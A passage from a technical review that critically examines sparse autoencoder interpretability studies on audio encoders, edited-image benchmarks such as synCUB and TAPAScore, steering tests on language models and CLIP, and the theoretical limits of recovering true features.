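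Randomly chosen latents did worse than the top-ranked ones in both tests, so the ranking finds relevant latents. However, neither test included an untrained SAE for comparison, and Korznikov and colleagues showed that partly random SAEs can do well in probing on language models.

### Erasing a vowel

Aparin and colleagues tested whether the SAE represents similar sounds separately, using recordings of five speakers reading letters of the alphabet. They removed the latents that best distinguish the letter "A" from the other vowels, one at a time, retraining the classifier after each removal. After 1,152 removals (19% of the dictionary), the classifier could hardly recognise "A". Its scores for the other vowels, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed above 0.75 until they had removed more than 27% of the latents.

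Over a range of about 500 removals, "A" has disappeared but the other vowels remain. This is some evidence of separate latents, but it isn't very strong, because removing units in order of their usefulness for "A" would tend to make "A" fail first in any representation.

The number of latents also depends heavily on the test.

| Test on a single vowel | Latents |
|---|---|
| Enough to recognise it | 1 or 2 |
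| Removed to erase it, classifier with regularisation | 160 to 400 |
| Removed to erase it, classifier without regularisation | More than 1,000 |

Aparin and colleagues prefer the last test because an unregularised classifier can use any trace of "A" that remains. But the SAE has more latents than the dataset has training recordings, so the classifier can fit those recordings using latents unrelated to vowels. They also report that it converged poorly. The point at which it fails therefore doesn't reliably show how many latents encode "A".

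The SAE did well in the first row, but one or two of HuBERT's own coordinates did just as well. The regularised test is more favourable to the SAE, since erasing a vowel took fewer latents than original coordinates.

### Latents for single sounds

Some sounds have their own latent. Aparin and colleagues used 1,000 labelled samples to find latents that separate one label from the rest at some threshold, and accepted any with an F1 above 0.5. Besides the laughter latents, they found latents for whispered speech in layers 1 to 5 of HuBERT, the best with an F1 of 0.6. They also found latents for sighing and sneezing in layers 1 to 7 of both models.

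The search chose latents and thresholds on the same samples it used for scoring, so a label with only two examples could get such a score by chance, as with purple underparts. This would almost never happen for a label with 50 examples.

They also looked for meanings that the labels didn't cover, by running an audio captioning model on the frames that activate a latent and summarising the captions with a language model. This method found latents for ringing alarms and chirping birds, but it worked poorly for speech. A latent for the syllable "ba" was described as "a man is speaking", because the captioning model had been trained mainly on music and other sounds.

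#### False detections of speech

Whisper sometimes transcribes speech from recordings that contain none. Aparin and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the latents to predict when Whisper would make this mistake. Whisper made it on about half of the recordings in WHAM, a collection of background noise, so always predicting a mistake would give an F1 of about 0.68. The best single latent scored 0.70 on WHAM, and all the latents together scored 0.82. On the other two collections, the best single latent scored 0.33 and 0.35, while 100 latents did about as well as all the latents.

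Shifting those 100 latents against the error cut false detections from 37% to 11% on average, while the word error rate on real speech rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. A simpler method, which shifts the activation along one direction without an SAE, had more false detections (22%) but a slightly lower word error rate (5.3%). Part of the SAE's improvement came from its reconstruction, which lowered false detections on WHAM from 51% to 36% with no latents changed.

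### Would another training run find the same latents?

According to the *AudioSAE* abstract, over 50% of latents remain consistent across random seeds. The test covers only HuBERT, and the result depends on the layer and the audio. The table shows the share of one SAE's 6,144 latents that had a counterpart in a second SAE trained with a different seed.

| Audio used for the comparison | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 7 | Layer 10 | Layer 12 |
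|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 7% | 29% | 48% | 70% | 51% |
| Sound events | 7% | 23% | 37% | 44% | 30% |
| Music | 6% | 25% | 41% | 55% | 37% |

Only three of the 15 values exceed 50%. On speech, 4,295 latents had a counterpart at layer 10 but only 419 at layer 1. The single-sound HuBERT latents for whispering and laughter come from layers 1 to 6, where agreement is low. They may well be robust, but we can't tell from the overall stability figure.

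The difference in seeds may not explain all of the low values. When Aparin and colleagues compared the finished layer 1 SAE with itself halfway through training, only 25% of its latents had a counterpart, against 82% at layer 10. The layer 1 latents were still changing a good deal, so longer training might improve agreement. Dead latents also lower these shares, since a latent that never fires cannot have a counterpart.

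The two pretrained encoders, HuBERT and Whisper, had few latents in common. At most 180 HuBERT latents (3%) had a counterpart in Whisper at any of the five layers, although both models have latents for laughter and sneezing. Aparin and colleagues suggest that differences in training data and objectives explain the low overlap.

### A lenient score for phonemes

Aparin and colleagues also report that the latents identify phonemes, the basic sounds of speech, with 0.92 accuracy for Whisper and 0.89 for HuBERT. They gave a latent a phoneme label if that phoneme was present in more than half of the frames where the latent was active. On new recordings, they counted a frame as correct if at least one active latent had the right label.

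This rule does not penalize wrong answers. Suppose four labelled latents fire on each frame, each is right half the time, and their errors are independent. At least one will be right on 94% of frames ($1 - 0.5^4$), even though half of the labels are wrong. About 50 latents are active per frame before any threshold, so several labelled latents could easily fire together.

The result shows that most frames activate some latent that is fairly specific to the right phoneme. To show that the code identifies the phoneme, a test would have to combine the latents into one answer per frame, for example by a vote, and an untrained SAE would have to do clearly worse under the same rule.

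### Singing techniques and vocal attributes

In *Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models More Explainable*, Mariotte, Lebourdais and colleagues (2025) studied recordings of 20 professional singers using ten techniques, such as vibrato and trill. They trained TopK SAEs with 2,048 latents on four pretrained encoders: HuBERT, the similar speech model WavLM, the music model MERT, and AST, which was trained to tag sounds of all kinds. They averaged the frames of each recording before training the SAEs.

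The accuracy of probes on the original activations served as an upper limit for the SAEs. At the best layer tested, these probes identified the technique with 82% accuracy for AST, 76% for MERT and about 73% for HuBERT and WavLM. At layer 12, accuracy fell to 60% for HuBERT and 55% for WavLM. If an SAE were trained only on the last layer of a speech model, much of this information would already be missing from its input.

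The SAEs had between 20 and 512 active latents. For AST, probes on the codes did about as well as probes on the activations when at least 102 latents were active, but much worse when only 20 were. The stability at the dense end is expected, because three of the six settings have more than 300 active latents for 768-dimensional activations, and the sparsity rule constrains the SAE very little there.

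Mariotte and colleagues then asked how many latents it takes to predict each of 88 acoustic measurements, including pitch, loudness and the steadiness of the voice. They fitted a linear regression with an L1 penalty and calculated its completeness, which is high when a few latents have most of the weight. If $p_i$ is latent $i$'s share of the total weight, the usual definition is

$$C = 1 + \frac{\sum_i p_i \ln p_i}{\ln n},$$

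where $n$ is the number of latents. Completeness is 1 if a single latent has all the weight and 0 if every latent has the same.

The SAEs predicted the measurements about as well as the original activations until the code became very sparse. Their completeness was higher and rose with sparsity, which is the best evidence so far that an SAE can concentrate audio attributes. However, completeness also depends on $n$. Ten equally weighted units give 0.70 in a dictionary of 2,048 latents but 0.65 among 768 coordinates, so the SAE would score slightly higher even if it needed the same number of units.

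The averages also cover only the ten measurements with the highest completeness, and these were chosen separately from the ten that were easiest to predict. A measurement that the regression can barely predict may have a high completeness because it has only one or two nonzero weights.

### Sound events and speech encoders

In the 2026 workshop paper *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues trained SAEs on a larger set of seven audio encoders and measured how many latents carry each encoder's evidence for a label. CLAP, an audio counterpart of CLIP trained on recordings paired with text, needed about eight latents on average. The speech encoders used more latents, and these were more polysemantic.

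They also distorted the recordings. A Whisper model's activations kept roughly the same direction, but the latents that mattered for classification stopped firing, and the classifier's score fell more than it did for any other encoder. A sparse code can therefore be more fragile than the activation it encodes, because a small change in the activation can push a latent below its threshold or out of the top $k$.

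### Accent, age and gender in speech codecs

Wang and colleagues (the codec researchers, not the designers of the sparsemax SAE) have published two studies of TopK SAEs on models that compress speech. In the March 2026 study, they averaged each recording's frames, trained SAEs on the averages, and used logistic regression to tell American from British accents. They ran the classifier on the full SAE code, on its on/off pattern alone, and on only the sizes of the active latents, sorted to hide which latent had which value.

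The table shows the change in F1, in points, relative to a probe on the original representation. For a representation with d coordinates, these SAEs have 10d latents and keep 0.05d of them active.

| Codec | Active latents | Original F1 | Full code | On/off only | Sizes only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnCodec (6 kbps) | 7 | 80.2 | −20.4 | −38.9 | −25.6 |
| DAC | 52 | 79.7 | −3.4 | −9.9 | −4.8 |
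| Mimi | 26 | 88.8 | −7.7 | −8.6 | −24.7 |
| SpeechTokenizer | 52 | 92.4 | −5.8 | −6.8 | −23.6 |

For Mimi and SpeechTokenizer, which were trained partly to imitate WavLM and HuBERT, the on/off pattern contains nearly all the accent information in the code. For EnCodec it seems to contain none, because the score falls to 41.3 and always answering "American" would score 41.1. A matching score based only on whether latents are on would therefore suit some audio representations much better than others.

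With DAC, oddly, the classifier identifies the accent almost as well from a sorted list of activation sizes as from the full code, even though the list doesn't show which latents fired. The recordings come from 11 datasets, so the classifier may partly have picked up differences in recording conditions.

Wang and colleagues treat a small loss as a sign of interpretability. They rank DAC first for American against British accents and SpeechTokenizer first for American against other accents. But a probe on the whole code shows only that the information survived. The ranking also favours wide representations, because they get more active latents. The number of active latents isn't the whole explanation, since a lower-bitrate EnCodec, also with seven, lost only 9.7 points.

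In the September study, Wang and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on single frames, then changed the latents to see whether the rebuilt speech changed. For each pair of groups, such as men and women, they selected the 30 latents most associated with each group. Wherever these latents were already active, they set the target group's to a chosen strength and the other group's to the negative of that strength.

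The effect was clearest for gender. Steering female voices towards male brought the predicted probability of a female speaker close to zero for all five codecs. Older voices became younger in every codec, but making young voices sound old was less reliable, and the largest shift raised the average predicted age to 52. Randomly chosen latents, tested only in Mimi, produced smaller shifts, so the selected latents do affect the trait. But steering them also generally made the speech less intelligible and lowered its predicted quality. Negative values may be part of the reason, because the decoder rarely or never receives them in training.

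Paek and colleagues tested properties that last only a moment by probing all the latents of ReLU SAEs frame by frame. Pitch was the easiest to read, and its accuracy of 0.75 to 0.87 across 66 classes changed little with sparsity. Accuracy ranged from 0.17 to 0.63 for loudness and from 0.17 to 0.46 for timbre, with 20 classes each. Without the same probes on the original representations, it's unclear whether the SAE or the audio model made loudness and timbre hard to read.

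### Music concepts and their names

Guinot and colleagues studied about 300 music concepts, such as genres, moods and instruments, in SAEs trained on CLAP and another model of music and text. As with CLIP, a latent's direction can be compared with the embedding of a word like "violin". Several latents usually stood out in this comparison rather than one, even in SAEs with very few active latents.

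Guinot and colleagues trained a small classifier on only these latents, the ones closest to a concept's name, and it detected the concept in recordings at about chance level (an AUC of about 0.5). They then searched for a sparse code whose reconstruction points towards the word's embedding while remaining typical of real audio. The latents in that code gave an AUC of roughly 0.65 to 0.80. Zaigrajew and colleagues used the same kind of similarity between words and directions to count "named concepts" in CLIP, so this result is a reason to check that those latents fire on the right images.

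### The same designs on images and audio

Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders*, trained the same designs on CLIP and CLAP. They wanted to fix a problem that contributes to such naming failures, which is that ordinary SAEs often learn separate latents for a concept in text and the same concept in images or sound, even though the pretrained encoder places the two close together.

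Their design adds a penalty on the codes $z$ and $w$ of a matching pair, such as a recording and its caption:

$$\lambda \sum_i \sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}.$$

If the recording activates one latent at 1 and the caption activates another at 1, the sum is 2. If both activate the same latent at 1, the sum is $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41, so sharing a latent lowers the penalty. A second version also masks parts of the codes at random during training. Kaushik and colleagues report that their approach gave more shared latents and fewer dead ones than a standard TopK SAE, for images as well as audio.

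This is a rare case of an SAE design improving on another in both modalities. But the main score measures whether the images or recordings that activate a latent resemble the texts that activate it. A design could score well without having a latent for "striped breast" or "laughter", so the study can't show which design recovers labelled attributes better.

### Are audio attributes more spread out?

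Aparin and colleagues conclude that erasing a speech concept takes hundreds or thousands of latents, whereas tens can be enough in language models. Other work on audio is consistent with this. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) describes emotion as distributed across multiple latents of a speech generator. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026) examines language models that accept audio and finds that the same share of a model's components recovers less of its performance on audio than on text. Neither paper compares audio with vision.

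Audio could plausibly differ from images because the cues for a vocal attribute can be spread across many sounds. A bird's striped breast is one pattern in one place, whereas a Scottish accent changes the vowels, the "r" and the melody of a sentence, and each cue is audible only when the relevant sound occurs. If an SAE has latents for particular phonemes, it could end up with accented versions of many of them and no latent for the accent itself. Many vocal attributes also vary by degree. Mariotte and colleagues found lower completeness for measurements with more varied values, as one would expect if each latent covers part of a range.

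However, the difference between thousands of latents for speech and a handful for images is largely due to the tests used. The large numbers come mostly from erasure tests, whereas the vision studies counted how many latents it takes to recognise an attribute. By the recognition measure, a vowel needs one or two latents, while half of the CUB attributes were matched to more than five.

The **labels** also differ. Single latents capture whispering and laughter, which are distinct events, but not accent or emotion. Similarly, in vision, SAEs match COCO's objects fairly well and CUB's finer attributes less well. Comparing accents in audio with giraffes in images would therefore confound the modality with the kind of attribute.

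**Pooling** could explain another part. CLIP's class token and CLAP's embedding are learned summaries. HuBERT and Whisper output only frames, and max-pooling their codes leaves many more latents active, so a long-lasting trait can affect many of them. This difference, along with the different training, may partly explain the contrast Batra and colleagues found between CLAP and speech encoders.

The effect of the SAE's design is untested. The audio results with reported scores come from TopK, BatchTopK and closely related SAEs, except for those of Paek and colleagues, who used ReLU SAEs. None come from prefix-nested SAEs. If an accent is spread across several latents because specialised latents have absorbed a general one, a prefix-nested SAE might represent it with fewer latents.

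The evidence is strongest for a difference within audio. Speech encoders spread speaker traits over many latents, while distinct sounds can have one latent or a few. Showing that audio concepts are spread over more latents than visual ones would require training the same SAE design, with the same dictionary size and $k$, on CLIP and CLAP, and matching both to equally common labels for distinct objects and sounds.

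## Testing whether a latent follows the attribute or something that occurs with it

A high matching or probe score shows that a latent and an attribute tend to occur together. Baselines and separate test images can rule out chance, but the latent may still respond to something else that usually accompanies the attribute. These checks also don't show whether the pretrained encoder uses the information.

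### What a high score leaves open

Klotz and colleagues found a likely case of the first problem in COCO. They matched the label "sports ball" to one latent of a TopK SAE with 2,048 latents, but the latent seems to detect tennis. The four images that activated it most were all tennis scenes. Two clearly contained a ball, one had the label, and one had neither the label nor a visible ball.

A latent like this can still score well. Suppose 56 of 1,000 photographs have the label "sports ball", and these are 36 of the set's 40 tennis scenes and 20 photographs of other ball games. A latent that fires on exactly the tennis scenes has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.75. It would score about the same on new photographs, because balls and tennis courts occur together in those too.

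An activation can also encode an attribute that the network doesn't use. For example, an activation might have one coordinate for a bird's shape and another for its stripes, while the next layer uses only the shape. A probe could detect the stripes perfectly and an SAE could have a latent for them, but changing that latent would never change the network's output.

Most latents never enter the matching score. CUB has 312 attributes, so groups of up to three latents per attribute can include at most 936 latents. In a dictionary of 4,096, at least 77% are therefore left out. With COCO's 80 labels, at least 94% are left out. An unmatched latent that detects tree bark is treated the same as one that fires at random. Klotz and colleagues suspect that some unmatched latents capture low-level or background properties that matter to the pretrained encoder, but they leave this as an open question.

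### Two sets of edited images

One can separate an attribute from what occurs with it by changing only the attribute. Klotz and colleagues used Flux2, an image-editing model, to make pairs of images for this purpose.

For synCUB, the editor received a photograph of a bird and a second photograph showing the desired attribute. It was prompted to change only that attribute, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and to keep the same bird, pose and background. The birds belong to 33 of CUB's 200 species, a selection taken from SUB, an earlier benchmark of generated birds with attributes that are unusual for their species. SUB compares different birds, so it can't show how a latent responds when one bird changes.

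For synCOCO, the editor removes every instance of one kind of object from an everyday scene. Klotz and colleagues chose the kind with the fewest instances, or the largest object if there was a tie. They didn't add objects, because the results would often look unrealistic, such as a car where a table had been.

They then trained image classifiers on the original photographs and flagged any pair where the classifier got the edited attribute wrong in either image.

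| | synCUB | synCOCO |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Swap one attribute for another | Remove one kind of object |
| Pairs generated | 3,063 | 9,000 |
| Share that the classifier flagged | 54% | 72% |
| Pairs that people checked | The flagged ones | All the unflagged and some of the flagged ones |
| Pairs kept | 2,933 | 2,534 |
| Attributes or objects covered | 43 | 79 |

In the manual check for synCOCO, people rejected 36% of the pairs that had passed the classifier, mostly because part of the object was still there.

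### Scoring the response

The test uses the groups of latents that FBMP matched to each attribute on the original photographs. A group's response to an edit is 1 if the group switches on, −1 if it switches off and 0 if it stays the same.

Let $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ be the average response of the groups matched to the added attributes, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ the average response of the groups matched to the removed ones. The targeted attribute perturbation alignment score, or TAPAScore, is

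$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}.$$

The second term has a minus sign because a group should switch off when its attribute disappears. The highest possible score is 2 on synCUB and 1 on synCOCO, where the first term is zero because nothing is added.

Suppose the editor turns a solid breast into a striped one in ten photographs, with these results:

| Group | Switches on | Switches off | Stays the same | Average response |
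|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Striped breast" (added) | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| "Solid breast" (removed) | 1 | 4 | 5 | −0.3 |

The TAPAScore is $0.5 - (-0.3) = 0.8$.

Suppose the "striped breast" group has three latents, each detecting a striped species by its shape and bill. The group could match the original photographs well, but the editor keeps the shape and bill, so the group stays the same in all ten pairs and its average response is 0. A group that is always on also gets 0. Klotz and colleagues found that untrained SAEs and random activations scored close to zero on both datasets, and that TAPAScore separated them from trained SAEs more clearly than any other measure they tried.

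### Results by design

The table describes how the TAPAScore of FBMP's groups changes as the dictionary grows from 128 to 4,096 latents.

| Design | CLIP, synCUB | DINOv2, synCUB | CLIP, synCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Peaks early, then falls sharply | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls less | Falls in large dictionaries |
| BatchTopK | Follows the matching score | Fairly stable | Falls in large dictionaries |
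| Matryoshka | Follows the matching score | Rises, best at the largest sizes | Best at 2,048, but low overall |
| JumpReLU | Fairly stable | Peaks at 256 to 512, then falls moderately | Falls only at 4,096 |

With CLIP on CUB, TopK's matching score rises as the dictionary grows to 2,048 latents, but its response to edited images gets much worse. Someone who chose the dictionary size by matching score alone would pick an SAE whose latents often fail to respond when the attribute changes. Similarly, JumpReLU on DINOv2 matches best with 4,096 latents but responds best with 256 to 512. Matryoshka shows the opposite pattern on DINOv2, matching best with 256 latents.

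Specialisation could explain TopK's decline, because a larger dictionary has room for more latents that each detect a single striped species. Another possible cause is that more latents compete for the same 32 places, so a small edit may not bring the right latent into the top 32. The study doesn't test either explanation.

Klotz and colleagues also varied $k$ for a TopK SAE with 1,024 latents on CLIP. The TAPAScore was best at $k = 32$ on synCOCO and at around $k = 16$ on synCUB. They recommend moderate dictionary sizes and a $k$ of 16 or 32.

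#### Does a good match predict a good response?

Klotz and colleagues calculated the correlation between the matching score and TAPAScore across SAE designs and dictionary sizes. On synCUB it was positive for every matching method, higher for groups than for single latents, and highest for groups selected by F0.5. On synCOCO it was close to zero for groups and negative for single latents. The matching score is therefore of some use in predicting which SAE will respond correctly to bird attributes, but not to COCO's objects. These correlations rest on few data points, four designs at six sizes, and neighbouring sizes of one design are hardly independent.

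#### Drift on untouched attributes

A good TAPAScore would mean less if every edit also switched many unrelated latents, so Klotz and colleagues measured how often the groups of latents matched to attributes the edit left alone changed state. The average rate was 0.21 on synCUB and 0.12 on synCOCO. On synCUB, it was 0.18 for TopK, 0.20 for JumpReLU and 0.24 for both BatchTopK and Matryoshka.

They describe this drift as low, but 0.21 means that about one unrelated group in five switches on or off when a single attribute changes. Random switching doesn't inflate the TAPAScore, because changes in the two directions cancel out, but it does suggest that the latents are less selective than one would like. Some of the drift may come from edits that changed more than they should have.

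### Limits of the edited images

Some synCUB pairs are faulty. Klotz and colleagues rechecked a sample without knowing which pairs the classifier had flagged, and they rejected 10.7% of the unflagged pairs, which they take as the remaining error rate. But they also rejected 20.7% of the flagged pairs, although the original review had removed only about 8% of all flagged pairs. If the sample was drawn before the original review removed any pairs, about 12% of the final synCUB set would fail the second check.

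A failed edit leaves the image unchanged and gives a response of 0, which lowers every design's score. Faulty pairs are therefore more likely to distort the scores than the ranking of the designs.

Coverage is a bigger limitation. synCUB includes only 43 of CUB's 312 attributes, and Klotz and colleagues favoured frequent attributes with confident labels, so the test can't show how SAEs treat rare ones. synCOCO has another gap because it doesn't add objects. A latent for "cluttered scene" could match the label "cup" and switch off when the cup is removed, but it would also switch off if a vase were removed.

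Errors in the labels used for matching can also lead FBMP to choose the wrong latents, which the edited images then test. Because the response depends only on whether a group is on, the test does not count a latent's drop from 3.0 to 0.2 when the stripes disappear.

It makes sense to run a supervised probe on the same pairs. If its prediction doesn't change either, the edit may have failed, or the pretrained encoder may not register the difference.

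For some sounds, a paired test could be simpler to build. Mixing a recorded laugh into a street recording adds laughter and leaves the other sounds in place, and the original recording is the other half of the pair. Changing only the accent would be much harder, because the speaker, words and timing would have to stay the same. In their audio experiments, Aparin and colleagues removed latents and Batra and colleagues distorted whole recordings, so neither isolated an attribute in this way.

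### Finding causes without labels

Edits can also test latents that have no label. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes an insertion test for Matryoshka SAEs on CLIP's patch activations. It starts with a blank image, adds patches of the original in order of their estimated importance, and measures how quickly the latent's activation returns. A transformer mixes information between patches, so the patch where a latent fires need not be the one that causes it to fire. The test locates the patches that cause it, but someone still has to work out what those patches have in common.

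### Changing a latent and watching the output

Edited images show what activates a latent. Testing whether the model uses the latent requires changing the latent's value, decoding the altered code and running the rest of the model on the result. Setting the value to zero is called ablation, and raising it is called steering.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) applies both to a toy model with known features. Even an exactly correct decoder direction isn't enough, because the latent may never fire when its feature is present. The paper scores an ablation by dividing the drop in the target feature's output by the average change in all the others. A drop of 0.8 with an average change of 0.1 elsewhere gives a ratio of 8. A ratio near 1 means that removing the latent affected its own feature about as much as it affected the others on average.

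*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* introduced targeted probe perturbation for language models. The method shows only what the researchers' probe relies on, which may differ from what the model relies on, so a latent's downstream effect on the model also matters.

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) changes an image along one direction of a dictionary and checks how an image classifier responds. For the class "freight car", a direction automatically named "tracks" was among the most influential. The altered images showed that it represented a view down the rails, often with no freight car. In another test, the researchers planted a shortcut between fireboats and water jets. Correcting the classifier's reliance on such directions raised its accuracy from 93.4% to 98.1% on images without a jet, but only from 98.8%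 to 99.3% on images with one. The larger gain on images without a jet is good evidence that the classifier had been using the jet.

#### Interpretability and steering in language models

Researchers could skip these tests if interpretable latents were also the ones that models use. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether they are, using 90 SAEs on three language models, with five designs and six levels of L0. They measured interpretability by how well a language model's description of a latent predicts where the latent fires. To measure steering, they raised a latent's activation and had a language model judge whether the resulting text expressed the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent.

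Kendall's $\tau_b$ between the SAEs' interpretability and steering rankings was 0.30, where 1 means the two scores order every pair of SAEs the same way and −1 means they always disagree. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time.

The relationship was strongest in sparse SAEs, with a $\tau_b$ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50 and 0.35 at 80. At L0s of about 520 and 820, it was slightly negative but not clearly different from zero. When the SAEs were grouped by architecture, $\tau_b$ ranged from 0.32 to 0.42 for BatchTopK, ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU. It was −0.20 for gated SAEs, which could be chance with 18 SAEs.

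The researchers then selected the latents that most changed the model's next-word predictions. This more than doubled the average steering score on each model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B. They report that the link with interpretability vanished after selection, with a $\tau_b$ of −0.07. But that figure compares interpretability with the percentage gain in steering, while the earlier one used the steering score itself. An SAE that improves from 0.10 to 0.30 gains 200% and one that improves from 0.20 to 0.40 gains 100%, but the second still steers better. So the result shows that interpretability doesn't predict how much an SAE gains from selection, but interpretability could still be related to the steering score after selection.

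#### The same question for CLIP

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2026) compared individual latents of a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents on CLIP. They named each latent automatically and scored its interpretability by how strongly the name matched the latent. To test steering, they gave LLaVA a white image, set the latent to a fixed value and asked for one word describing what the image showed. The steering score was the similarity between that word and the latent's name. Raising a latent named "dishwasher" produced the answer "dishwasher", but raising one named "rubble" produced "shadow".

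| | Below-average steering | Above-average steering |
|---|---|---|
| **Above-average interpretability** | 19.9% | 18.8% |
| **Below-average interpretability** | 36.3% | 25.0% |

About half of the interpretable latents therefore steer poorly. The share of latents that are above average on both properties is only slightly higher than the 17.0% expected if the properties were unrelated.

Poor steering in this test is a reason not to assume that a latent with a clear meaning has a clear effect, but it doesn't prove that CLIP makes no use of the latent. The test measures LLaVA's output, and LLaVA may not use everything that CLIP uses. A white image with one latent forced on is also unlike anything either model normally processes.

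Kulkarni and colleagues delete the latents that score worst on the two measures combined and add units trained on concepts the user chooses. They report average improvements of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steering. The added units make the model partly supervised, so it is no longer a test of what an SAE finds without labels.

### When can an SAE recover the true features?

An SAE might also fail because the features can't be recovered from the activations at all. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this mathematically in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*. They assume that an activation is a sum of true features, $x = Wf$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions and $f$ contains their strengths. Each feature is absent with probability $S$, independently of the others. Their SAE has no biases and uses the same directions to encode and decode.

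They prove that when features share dimensions as opposite pairs or regular polygons, the arrangements Elhage and colleagues saw in toy models, the true directions give the lowest possible reconstruction error. But the resulting code,

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f),$$

can still be wrong. In the example of three colours at 120° to each other, an input with 0.7 red, 0.5 green and 0.3 blue gives a code of 0.3, 0 and 0. Green and blue vanish, and red shrinks by more than half.

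If two features with strengths 1.0 and 0.8 point in opposite directions, the activation contains only their difference, 0.2. The SAE reconstructs this activation perfectly with a code of 0.2 for the first feature and 0 for the second. An input with 0.2 of the first feature and none of the second has the same activation, so no method could distinguish the two inputs using only the activation. The pretrained encoder lost that information before the SAE was applied.

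Full recovery is possible when $S$ approaches 1, so that an input almost never contains more than one feature. The true directions then give the correct code, provided no two of them have a positive dot product. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, this is the only optimal solution. In simulations with 200 features in 20 dimensions, Cui and colleagues found that the average latent responded to fewer features as features became rarer.

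A CUB photograph has 32 labelled attributes on average, so it is far from meeting this condition. Cui and colleagues conclude that full disentanglement is impossible at realistic levels of sparsity. This conclusion is stronger than their proofs support, because features interfere only if their directions overlap, and real SAEs have biases or thresholds that can suppress weak interference. The number of true features active in a typical CLIP activation is also unknown.

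As a partial remedy, they give less weight in the loss to coordinates that mix many features. On the language model Pythia-160M, this raised an automated interpretability score by 3.8 percentage points on average. On a small image network, it also improved a measure of how often the images that activate a latent most strongly belong to the same class. The researchers had also used that measure to set the weights, which favours their method.

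The assumption that features occur independently is hard to defend for birds. Suppose striped breasts and brown backs always occur together in the training photographs, and with equal strength. If their directions $s$ and $b$ are perpendicular and of length 1, the activations contain only multiples of $s + b$. A single latent with the direction $(s+b)/\sqrt{2}$ reconstructs them perfectly, so a second latent wouldn't improve the reconstruction. That single latent would match both attributes. Its pre-activation is 1.41 for a bird with both. If an editor changed only the back to grey, the pre-activation would drop to 0.71 and the latent would stay on. The same would happen if the editor removed only the stripes, so the latent would get a response of 0 for both attributes.
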